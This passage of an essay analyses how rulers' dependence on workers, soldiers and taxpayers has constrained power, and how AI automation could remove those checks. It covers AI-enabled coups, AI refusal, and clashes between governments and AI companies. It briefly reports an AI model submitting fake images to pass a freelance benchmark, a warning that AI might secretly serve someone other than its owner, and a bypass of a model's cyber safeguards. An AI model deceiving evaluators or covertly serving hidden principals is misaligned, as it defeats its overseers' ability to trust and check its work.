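North and Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, solved this problem. Parliament now controlled taxes and could check how the Crown spent them, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. He needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people, to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could not easily rob the lenders either, since only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both. Kings also knew that Parliament could remove them, since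 it had already removed two.

The figures changed dramatically:

| | Before or soon after the Revolution | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt | about £1 million (1688) | nearly £17 million (1697) |
| Debt as a share of national income | 2 to 3 percent (1688) | about 40 percent (1697) |
| Interest on long-term loans | 14 percent (1693) | 3 percent (1731) |

A government that borrows much more usually has to pay a higher interest rate, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government.

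They also think that Parliament might have lost its struggle with the Crown if England had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. That is plausible for 1642. But although an army protects a ruler from other groups, he needs its officers, who are themselves a group. In 1688, James II had an army of more than 20,000 men, which was little use to him because John Churchill and several other commanders went over to William.

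Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepts that the new vetoes helped but denies that they were enough. Most members of both Houses were landowners, who had good reason to favor default because the government serviced its debt partly through a land tax. Financiers, the main lenders, held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the Commons. The landowners' veto might therefore have protected their own interests without protecting the lenders.

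According to Stasavage, the lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners wanted war against France, toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, and a Protestant on the throne. They needed the financiers' votes for these aims and supported repayment of the debt in return. Party leaders maintained the bargain by meeting often, passing instructions to members and influencing who could stand for election. In the Parliament of 1708 to 1710, a mostly landowning Whig majority even voted to raise the land tax.

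Stasavage tests his explanation by looking at party politics, because control of the government changed while the constitution stayed the same. The Tories, who opposed the Whigs and disliked the debt, took over the ministry in 1710 and won a landslide in the Commons that October. Between July and November, shares in the Bank of England, the government's main lender, fell by 20 percent. The government then had to pay higher interest on its long-term loans. Rates dropped after the Whigs returned to power in 1715. He estimates that between 1690 and 1730, rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both Houses than when the Tories did, after adjusting for inflation, the amount borrowed and the general downward trend.

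Stasavage had few loans to work with, and a war that began in 1702 ended between the two changes of government. British rates also tended to move with Dutch ones, so part of the long fall probably had nothing to do with Parliament. But the war cannot easily explain why rates rose in 1710, eight years into the fighting. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), he concludes that lenders' confidence became secure only in 1715.

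In France, by contrast, Stasavage reports that someone proposed in 1715 to give representative institutions more power so that it would be easier to repudiate the debt. He also compared many more European states, and summarises the results in the University of Oxford's *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit*. City-states could borrow early and cheaply because the merchants who lent the money also dominated the town councils. Larger states with active parliaments had, on average, no better access to credit than those with inactive parliaments or none.

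Other historians doubt that 1688 was much of a turning point. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports their objections that the main reforms came gradually and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards, but he still defends 1688 as a watershed because of a different set of reforms. Stasavage better explains the ups and downs between 1700 and 1715. His explanation still depends on North and Weingast's vetoes, since a coalition that supported repayment could have done little if the king had been free to ignore Parliament.

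### Rulers with oil

If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, rulers with another source of income should share less power. Spain's American silver suggests this, and researchers can study many more cases with oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), with its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of its economy. He adjusted for the country's previous score, income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to a group of mostly rich Western countries.

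Countries that depended on oil were less democratic than expected after this adjustment. For a country as dependent as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of the economy, the estimated difference is 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross thinks this is because farming employs far more people and its income goes mostly to private producers. A government that wants a share of that income has to tax them.

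Ross then looked for reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic a year later, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Government spending, which can buy support, accounted for about 7 percent of the effect, and military spending for about 6 percent. The effect of taxes disappeared within two or three years. Lower reliance on taxes may therefore explain part of oil's effect, but apparently not most of it. Ross also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for representation.

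Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that Ross mostly compared different countries. If the Gulf states were already monarchies before anyone found oil there, and Norway was already a democracy, comparing them could make oil look like the cause of a much older difference. Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as their income from resources grew, and found no general tendency to do so. Ross had himself reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself.

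That comparison has a weakness too. A country that scores 0 before it finds oil cannot score any lower afterwards. If oil kept it from becoming a democracy, its score would stay at 0 and the comparison would miss the effect. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing countries that depended on resources with others in the same region that did not, but those neighbours may have differed in other ways.

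Andersen and Ross replied that a study covering two centuries could miss an effect that began late. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments in many countries took over the industry, far more of the money went directly to rulers. Andersen and Ross find that oil has made democracy less likely since about 1980. This fits the idea that rulers share power with people whose money they need, but Andersen and Ross chose the dividing date after seeing the earlier results.

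Nobody can assign oil fields to countries at random, so this dispute may never be fully settled. The most believable claim is the narrow one supported by Caselli and Tesei (2011) in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*. They found that sudden gains from natural resources made autocracies more autocratic but had no effect on the political system in democracies. Norwegians could already vote their government out before the oil arrived, and they kept that power. Kuwait's merchants had supplied much of their ruler's revenue, and their political influence shrank when he no longer needed their money.

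A ruler with oil still needs workers to produce it. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within weeks. The Shah left the country in January 1979. The workers' strike committees briefly had a say in running the industry, but the new Islamic government then took control of it. The workers had helped bring down a ruler, as the plebs had frightened the senate, but they did not get a lasting office like the tribunate.

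## When AI does the work that rulers needed people for

In 1978 the Shah could not replace his striking oil workers fast enough to save his government. Several recent writers on AI ask what would happen if a ruler could. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers have accepted limits partly because they needed other people as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. AI systems, including robots, will become able to do most of this work.
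3. A group whose work and money a ruler doesn't need loses its leverage over him.
4. So social groups become less able to check a ruler, even if every law stays the same.

History supports the first premise fairly well, although Ross's study of oil suggests that dependence on taxpayers is only part of the explanation. The second premise is a forecast. The third assumes that people have nothing else, such as a vote, that a ruler must respect, and several of the objections dispute this assumption.

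The conclusion is most damaging to the mixed constitution, which relies on such groups. Suppose the Commons keep their right to refuse taxes, but the king gets all the money he needs from a company that runs on AI. He could then pay for his army even if they voted no.

### Workers and taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two kinds of influence that people have over governments and companies. People exert the first deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and have the second because governments and companies need them. A government that depends on taxes from engineers, for example, has to train engineers and can't let too many of them fall ill or emigrate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

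Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century. If most of that money went to the owners of AI systems, the government would collect its taxes from them and would lose less by neglecting everyone else. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies would adopt AI to keep up with their competitors and governments would adopt it to keep up with other countries.

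Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people make them money or could threaten their power. Technology companies, for example, have done their employees' laundry because the employees make them money. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of this incentive once AI earns the money instead. It could be worse than dependence on oil, because an oil state still needs people to run it and its rulers know that the oil will run out.

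Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI companies supplied a share of government revenue like oil's in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In 2022, taxes on all companies supplied 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Oman is a problem for the simple version of the argument. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, both later earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in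 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog think such differences depend on how threatened the rulers feel. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' money may still treat them well if he fears them, so soldiers and police matter more to the argument than taxes.

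The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the extreme case. A feudal lord could treat his peasants harshly, but he depended on them for food and needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run the estate. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which farm the family's land and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything or pays wages, so the state has no transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. Few families could make everything they needed, since robots require chips, metals and electricity, but they might get these from other owners rather than from workers.

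### Soldiers

Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that even a despot has to persuade somebody. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to lead his guards like men, through their opinions. A ruler with an army of machines would not have to persuade even the guards.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would make it easier to stop a protest before it grew.

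Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and people before. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. The link between weapons and power is suggestive but loose, since infantry with iron weapons also served the Roman emperors.

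Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry more about a sudden change. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Today the leader of a coup has to convince soldiers to join. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because most soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the others to be loyal too. If machines that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, that person would not have to convince anyone. The paper also warns that an AI system might secretly serve someone other than its official owner, and that only a few people might have access to the most capable systems.

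The leader could later replace the allies who had helped him. In the case of 3, 4 and 5, the third party was protected because a potential ally feared being next. That fear protects nobody if the leader doesn't need an ally.

These dangers depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when the three were writing. But they don't require a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

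### Officials who refuse

Under the separation of functions, each branch still acts through people, although the arrangement looks safer at first than the mixed constitution because it never relied on social classes. If a court orders a prisoner's release, a jailer has to open the door. If Congress forbids a payment, someone in the treasury has to stop it, whatever the president says.

In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the third official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The two refusals caused such an uproar that the government appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks. If an AI system had simply sent the dismissal letter, the public would have had much less warning.

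Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and tells them to prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on whether the directives are legal. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts let the president continue. Resignation is a weak threat here because it empties posts the president wanted to fill with AI anyway.

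Officials could lose the power to block a ruler by refusing orders long before AI can do all of their work. Suppose a ministry needs 1,000 officials to carry out an unlawful order, and only one in five is willing. The president is 800 people short, so the order fails. If AI takes over 800 of the posts, the 200 willing officials can fill the rest.

This assumes that he can find willing officials who can do the remaining jobs. If those jobs need rare skills, a few specialists might have more leverage than the whole ministry had before, as the oil workers did in Iran. It is hard to know in advance which would happen.

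The legislature's control of money would also weaken. The yearly army grants that Montesquieu recommended restrain a king because soldiers expect regular pay. Machines that replace soldiers need electricity and repairs, but a ruler who has already bought them could keep using them for some time after the legislature stopped paying.

Legislators and judges might come to depend on AI as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask it which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If all three branches used the same company's system, they could obey every rule against one person serving in more than one branch and still get their advice from the same source.

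Governments have good reasons to want this technology. AI officials would not take bribes or build up private followings, and human officials sometimes refuse good orders as well as bad ones. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, defying the federal courts, and President Eisenhower had to send paratroopers to get them in. An obedient administration would have helped the students, but it would have been just as useful to a president who wanted to keep them out. Some people therefore want AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, though this proposal has its own difficulties.

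### Who would still have leverage?

Harrington's point that armies have to be fed applies to machines too. Machines need chips, software and electricity, so whoever supplied these could withhold them. Carvalho expects much of the leverage that workers lose to pass to AI companies. The companies could withdraw their systems from a country, which would have an effect like a national strike. A government that had lost much of its income tax revenue would also have to bargain with them over new taxes, and they might demand a say in how it spent the money.

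Such a company would be in the same position as the private owner in case D. Several rival companies might restrain the ruler and one another, but, like Rome's nobles, they would give ordinary people little protection when they agreed.

Carvalho admits that AI companies would have much less power if anyone could build and run advanced AI cheaply, because a company can't threaten to cut off a customer who can run an equally good system independently. He wrote just after the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American ones at a much lower cost. If advanced AI does become cheap for everyone, he thinks power might collect in the companies that sell services built on it, as it did with Google and Amazon after the internet became common. His worry about workers remains either way, since spreading cheap robots among many owners doesn't make those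 owners need workers any more.

Cheap AI could also weaken the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free country stays in the corridor as long as the state and society are each strong enough to limit the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state enormous powers of surveillance and control, or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its authority over them. For example, a company with its own robot guards and system for settling disputes would need the police and the courts less.

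In the second case, people stop needing the government, so the government loses leverage. The two dangers can occur together. A state might be able to watch every tenant in the country and still be unable to make its main AI supplier pay tax.

### How much of the work can AI do?

The latest figures show rapid progress on some kinds of office work:

| | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
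| Freelance projects completed to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours completed without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

The first row comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan describes it in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Its 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis, and professionals took a median of 11.5 hours to complete one. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system in July 2026 scored 16.1 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, about twice the score of two other leading models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

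The second row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures work inside the company. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, did best at monitoring the training of new models, succeeding 79 percent of the time, but succeeded only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At those prices, AI is not always a cheap replacement for a person.

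People also still make the important decisions at OpenAI. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Completing a task is also different from doing a job. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So AI can't yet replace most office workers, but a score that rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months suggests that it might eventually.

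None of these tests covers armed force or public administration, which matter most to the argument. A freelance project has a written brief, files and a finished product. A soldier at a checkpoint has to deal for months with bad weather and people trying to deceive him. A tax inspector may have to visit a farm, argue with its owner and defend the decision in court.

Governments can also be slow to act on AI findings. Bullock and colleagues describe a system that correctly identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed on site that the firms didn't exist. The department still followed up slowly and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for handling the results.

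A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would also need some way to check its work. Xinzhiyuan reports that when AI systems marked the freelance projects, they gave one model almost three times the score it got from human reviewers. In one project, that model had submitted fake images of a 3D design, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the design itself. For now, a ruler without human experts might not know whether his tax office had collected any tax. The people who can tell him have some leverage, though there may be few of them.

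### Votes and property

People who don't work can still have political power. In rich countries, pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend more on average on pensions than on education. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to upset them. Voting might protect everyone else in the same way if AI took their jobs. Norway's experience with oil is an encouraging precedent.

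Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less as governments become more complicated and depend less on the public's cooperation. They also think that paying everyone an income from AI profits would move the danger from the economy to the state. Citizens would then depend on the government for income, instead of the government depending on them for taxes.

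Property has a similar weakness. Shares in AI companies would give people money of their own, and Harrington would have expected a republic if enough people owned them. But a share is only useful if a court will enforce the owner's rights and somebody will carry out the court's decision.

Pensioners show that a group can do well without working, as long as officials count the votes honestly and the losing side leaves office. In Norway, oil revenue replaced some tax revenue, but the country still had human soldiers, police and civil servants. Norway is therefore good evidence that voting can survive when people lose one kind of leverage over their rulers, but much weaker evidence that it can survive when they lose every kind.

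Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, so governments with an incentive to neglect people may not do so soon. They also accept that great wealth might keep everyone comfortable, but doubt that people should rely on an arrangement that leaves them without power. Any delay could help if people use it to protect themselves with the votes they have. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that some agreements to share power will be possible only before AI starts to dramatically speed up technological progress.

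### Work that stays human

Another objection is that people will still want humans to do certain jobs. Parents, for example, may always prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that even if parents want human teachers, powerful organisations will have no incentive to pay for schools, because educated workers will no longer earn them anything. That goes too far, since voters can demand schools and rich parents will pay for them.

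A better reply is that a job can survive without giving anyone leverage over a ruler. A teachers' strike, for example, is a serious problem for parents, but it worries a ruler only if he needs the parents, or needs the pupils to become engineers or soldiers.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests a different way useful work might protect people from a ruler that nobody can punish, in this case an AI system far more capable than any human. If several such rulers compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to take less. Even if people cannot leave, a ruler who plans to stay will let them keep enough to go on producing, much like the official who steals a little every year so that he can keep his job. Both restraints depend on people producing something the ruler wants, so they would be weakest in the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

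People might also become less able to do the work. Carvalho gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that at first performed like the median entrant in programming contests. Its successor beat 85 percent of entrants. A student who sees this has less reason to learn to program, so the same system may beat an even larger share of the next generation without improving. A government that had relied on AI for twenty years might then find it hard to go back to human officials.

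### Citizens with AI of their own

AI could also help people resist. A tenants' group could use it to read a thousand pages of budget documents, prepare a lawsuit or keep in touch with similar groups elsewhere. That might make it easier for a large, scattered group to act together.

Drago and Laine take this possibility seriously but expect AI to replace workers before it greatly improves cooperation. Governments can use the technology too. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. AI companies also use their newest models for months before releasing them, so a government with early access could stay ahead of its opponents.

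Better organisation helps most when a group has something to withhold. A million strikers have little leverage if nobody needs their work, but they can still fill the streets of the capital. The outcome has then often depended on whether soldiers would act against them. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, large crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building. An elite KGB unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed after three days. AI could help people assemble a crowd like that, but a government that could send machines instead of soldiers might not face such a refusal.

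## Proposed counterweights in an economy run by AI

If a government could send machines against a crowd, someone other than its soldiers would have to be able to refuse it. Countries have had to replace a lost counterweight before. In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), the French nobleman Alexis de Tocqueville asked what could take the place of the aristocracy. He argued that nobles could defy a king because they had land, followers and a rank of their own, while each citizen in a society of equals is too weak to do this alone. He thought citizens could make up for this by forming associations, which could be as rich and as hard to bully as a great lord, and that a free press would let one wronged person appeal to the whole nation. He also thought American lawyers partly filled the nobles' role, because their training made them attached to rules and slow to follow a crowd.

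A century later the economist John Kenneth Galbraith looked for replacements in the market. In *American Capitalism* (1952) he argued that when a few large companies dominate one side of a market, the people on the other side have good reason to organise. He called the result "countervailing power". The retailer Sears, Roebuck, for example, bought so many tyres that Goodyear sold them to it at 29 to 40 percent below the usual price. Unions grew strongest where employers were powerful, as in steel. Galbraith admitted that countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply. A manufacturer with plenty of other customers can ignore a large buyer, and an employer can agree to a union's wage demand and charge its customers more.

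Both men relied on people whom others needed. A steel company had to settle a strike because it could not make steel without steelworkers. If machines make the steel, the company can wait out a strike, even if the union keeps its offices and members.

Today's proposed counterweights would have to meet the same five conditions as the wool merchants: resources of their own, a distinct interest, the ability to act together, a recognised share in decisions, and something the ruler cannot easily replace.

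| Candidate | What it could withhold | From whom | Why it might yield or collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a separate actor | Its work | Anyone who uses it | Its owner can retrain it |
| AI that refuses to help seize power | Help with the seizure | Users, and perhaps its developer | Retraining, deception, or a more obedient rival |
| AI companies | Their models | The government | Bans, contracts and other suppliers |
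| The government | Permission to sell | AI companies | It wants the models too |
| Rival developers | Their models | A ruler, or each other's customers | One willing supplier may be enough |
| The public as owners | New capital and shareholders' votes | AI companies | Owners are scattered, and companies may stop needing their money |
| Assemblies chosen by lot | Consent | The government | The government can ignore their advice |

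### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper doesn't claim that these systems are conscious. It counts something as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. When a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, the bank is responding to the system much as it would to a regulator.

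They distinguish five kinds of power that any of the four actors might hold:

- economic power, the ability to allocate or withhold money, labour and other resources
- epistemic power, control over data and over what people accept as fact
- narrative power, the ability to shape how people interpret those facts
- authoritative power, which rests on people accepting someone's right to command
- physical power, the use or threat of force and control over movement

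They think AI currently has the most influence over facts and their interpretation. This influence can lead to other kinds of power. For example, a system that analyses intelligence for an army also affects where the army shoots.

Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors also list ways in which each actor can check the others. People can refuse to use AI, governments can ban it, and companies control its training. Their examples of AI checking the other actors are much less like checks. AI may move too fast for regulators, manipulate prices or put people out of work. These could hurt a government or a company, but the ability to cause harm is not enough to make something a counterweight. It has to be able to refuse something and allow it again when the other side changes course.

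Their proposals are mostly ways for people to control AI. Local communities could veto its use in their area, and its authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. Humans could override it where the stakes are high, and it could not sentence criminals or decide asylum claims. An independent body could demand documents, and anyone who used AI on other people would have a legal duty to act in those people's interest. They also want competing developers and some publicly owned AI. Several of these ideas are sensible, but they would not make AI a check on a ruler.

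An AI system also fails the test of a distinct interest if its owner can retrain it. The merchant with a royal licence was more independent, because the king could ruin him but could not make him want a higher wool tax. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. A public outcry led it to drop the algorithm four days after the A-level results came out. A profession that had lost its role so quickly would have protested. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe AI's authority as borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it.

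They also point out that AI can be hard to remove once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around it. This is true of many systems, and it gives leverage to whoever controls them. If a hospital cannot work without a supplier's software, for example, the supplier can raise the price.

An AI system that nobody could retrain might have an interest of its own, but then people would need a counterweight to it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers whether a superintelligent system with authority over a limited area would meet six requirements, including accountability and the ability of humans to correct it. He finds structural failures on four. One of those four requirements is freedom from domination, which in the republican tradition means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, even power they never use, so a kind ruler whom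 nobody can challenge also violates it.

Rost also explains why adding overseers might not help. A legislature, a court and an auditor can each watch a central bank, and one may notice what the others miss. But to oversee a superintelligent system, all three would need to understand what it was doing, and if none could, all three checks would fail together.

### AI that refuses to help

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing how its AI model Claude should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to make up for those of officials and soldiers whom a ruler no longer needs. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the line that extends this to requests from Anthropic.

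In the ministry where AI had taken over 800 of 1,000 posts, AI that refused to obey could restore the protection that unwilling officials used to provide, because the president would again have no one willing to do the work of those 800 posts. In one way the AI would be more reliable than the officials, because copies of the same model don't have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust one another to stick to it. But a single change in training could make the AI obey in all 800 posts.

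The political economist Andrew Hall makes this objection in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. It could retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious toleration and wrote philosophy, but whose successors did not have to share his views. Anthropic's views might also change after a takeover or new leadership. Hall contrasts this with the English settlement after 1688, which kings had good reason to keep.

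Hall is right about Anthropic, but his objection matters less for its customers. A mayor or minister who uses Claude cannot retrain it, so a refusal could stop them even if it could not stop the company. The government could still try to influence Claude through Anthropic. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI predicts that regulators will take an interest in documents like Anthropic's constitution because they influence how models behave. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

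Retraining still takes people, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist. This is probably the best protection against Anthropic's own leaders, but it gets weaker as AI does more of the company's research.

Even a model built to refuse some requests has to recognise which ones it should refuse. If a model had helped with transport at Little Rock, it might have seen only a request for trucks, whether the soldiers were going to defy the court or to enforce its order. A user could also lie about the purpose or divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. In a dispute like the one over the militia in 1642, the model would also have to decide between two sides that each claimed the law supported them, and refusing both would favour the side that needed its help less.

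A refusal can also go unnoticed. Richardson's resignation in 1973 was effective largely because the whole country heard about it. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* notes that employees who comply with an illegal request may still alert the public, a restraint that disappears in a fully automated institution. If Claude declines to write an unlawful order and tells no one else, the official can ask another model. Letting AI report its users would help, but it would also give whoever received the reports a very effective network of informers.

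Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven people to watch Anthropic. They would have a contractual right to see its safety tests and internal deliberations. A vote of the board or a petition from employees could delay the release of a model by 90 days. This would give outsiders a recognised share in the company's decisions. But a company that wanted to seize power might use a model internally without ever releasing it, so the board would also need some authority over internal use.

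Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, as an example of enforcement by contract. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) treats the same board as a warning. Meta eventually gave it more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board. The board could review individual decisions under rules that Meta still controlled. Hall's board would have the same weakness unless its contract stopped Anthropic from changing the board's powers or firing its members.

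### The government and the AI companies

A company can also refuse a request itself instead of leaving the decision to its model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the US government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company, and Anthropic went to court.

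Anthropic had withheld something the government wanted, but the government could buy from other companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's refusal may have protected its reputation and principles, but it could not by itself stop the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance.

The government's power over the company was much greater. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Soon afterwards Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

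On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration had found only minor software flaws, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official said the government had used export controls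 only after begging the company for hours to cooperate. The government did not publish details of a specific threat.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining export controls. Fable 5 was back on general release by the next day, but ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was available only to American organisations that the government had approved.

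This is good evidence that a government can check an AI company, since the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in an evening. It is much weaker evidence that a company can check a government, because Anthropic complained publicly but obeyed at once. It kept its other models available, so it never tested what it could gain by withholding them.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June said that appropriate safeguards were now in place. The government may also have worried about the cost of the ban. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could turn it off. If this concern influenced the decision, the customers had some leverage over the government because they could buy elsewhere.

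The Commerce Department had also combined functions that a separation of powers keeps apart. It made a rule for one company, enforced it, and decided when the company had done enough. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export control law unprecedented and says it raises legal questions. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a process set out in a statute. Congress would then write a general rule, and a court could consider whether Fable 5 broke it. But a court might have taken longer than 18 days, a serious disadvantage if a model really were dangerous.

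The two sides might also stop checking each other. A government wants the best models before anyone else, and a large company may welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals. They could cooperate at the public's expense, much as James Mill expected the king and the nobles to do. Stanger reports that in August officials privately sent the detailed framework for early access to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and will not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the system voluntary in name only. Secrecy may be necessary for some security tests, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the government is restraining the companies or favouring them.

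In *Locked Down*, Leicht proposes dividing these security powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. Any of them could then object to a private bargain. This would be most useful if the outside bodies had their own experts and did not depend on the government or the companies for money.

### Several rival developers

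Competition makes it harder for one company to become the private owner in case D. It also lets outsiders test what officials say. For instance, Anthropic could answer the claim that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous partly because people could compare it with GPT-5.5.

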